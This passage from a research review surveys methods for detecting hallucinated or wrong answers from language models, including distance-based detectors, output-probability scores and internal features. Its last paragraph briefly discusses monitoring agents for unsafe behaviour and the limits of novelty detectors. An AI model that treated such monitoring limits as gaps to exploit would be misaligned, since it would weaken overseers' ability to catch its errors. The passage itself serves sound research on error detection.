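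The researchers suggest this happens because a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its features need not look unusual. The distances were also fitted to other examples of the same task, so the test included little unfamiliar data for them to detect. The test is good evidence against using these distances to catch everyday errors, but weaker evidence about errors caused by a change of task or source.

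One of the four tasks used fairly long source documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and most scores were weak there. For the largest model, answer length was the best signal, with an AUROC of 75%. Scores based on the answer's probability did better on short factual questions, but no score was reliable everywhere.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also help decide when to abstain. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Mahalanobis distance as efficient at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but reports that such methods had previously done worse than trivial baselines at deciding which answers to withhold. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts existing detectors to the structure of language models and reports that the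 adapted detectors identify hallucinations in reasoning tasks from a single answer.

A model's internal features may also add little to the signals in its output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output signals into one strong baseline. Adding internal features to this baseline raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.4 points in open-ended generation and 3.9 points in multiple-choice questions.

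There is less evidence for agents, which call tools and act over many steps. *ReDAct* (2026) uses an agent's uncertainty to decide when it should defer. Feng and colleagues, who paired novelty detectors with safety classifiers, include tool use in their benchmark, with training data in which every function call succeeds. But they aim to detect unsafe behaviour, and an agent can also fail at a task without causing harm or doing anything that looks new.
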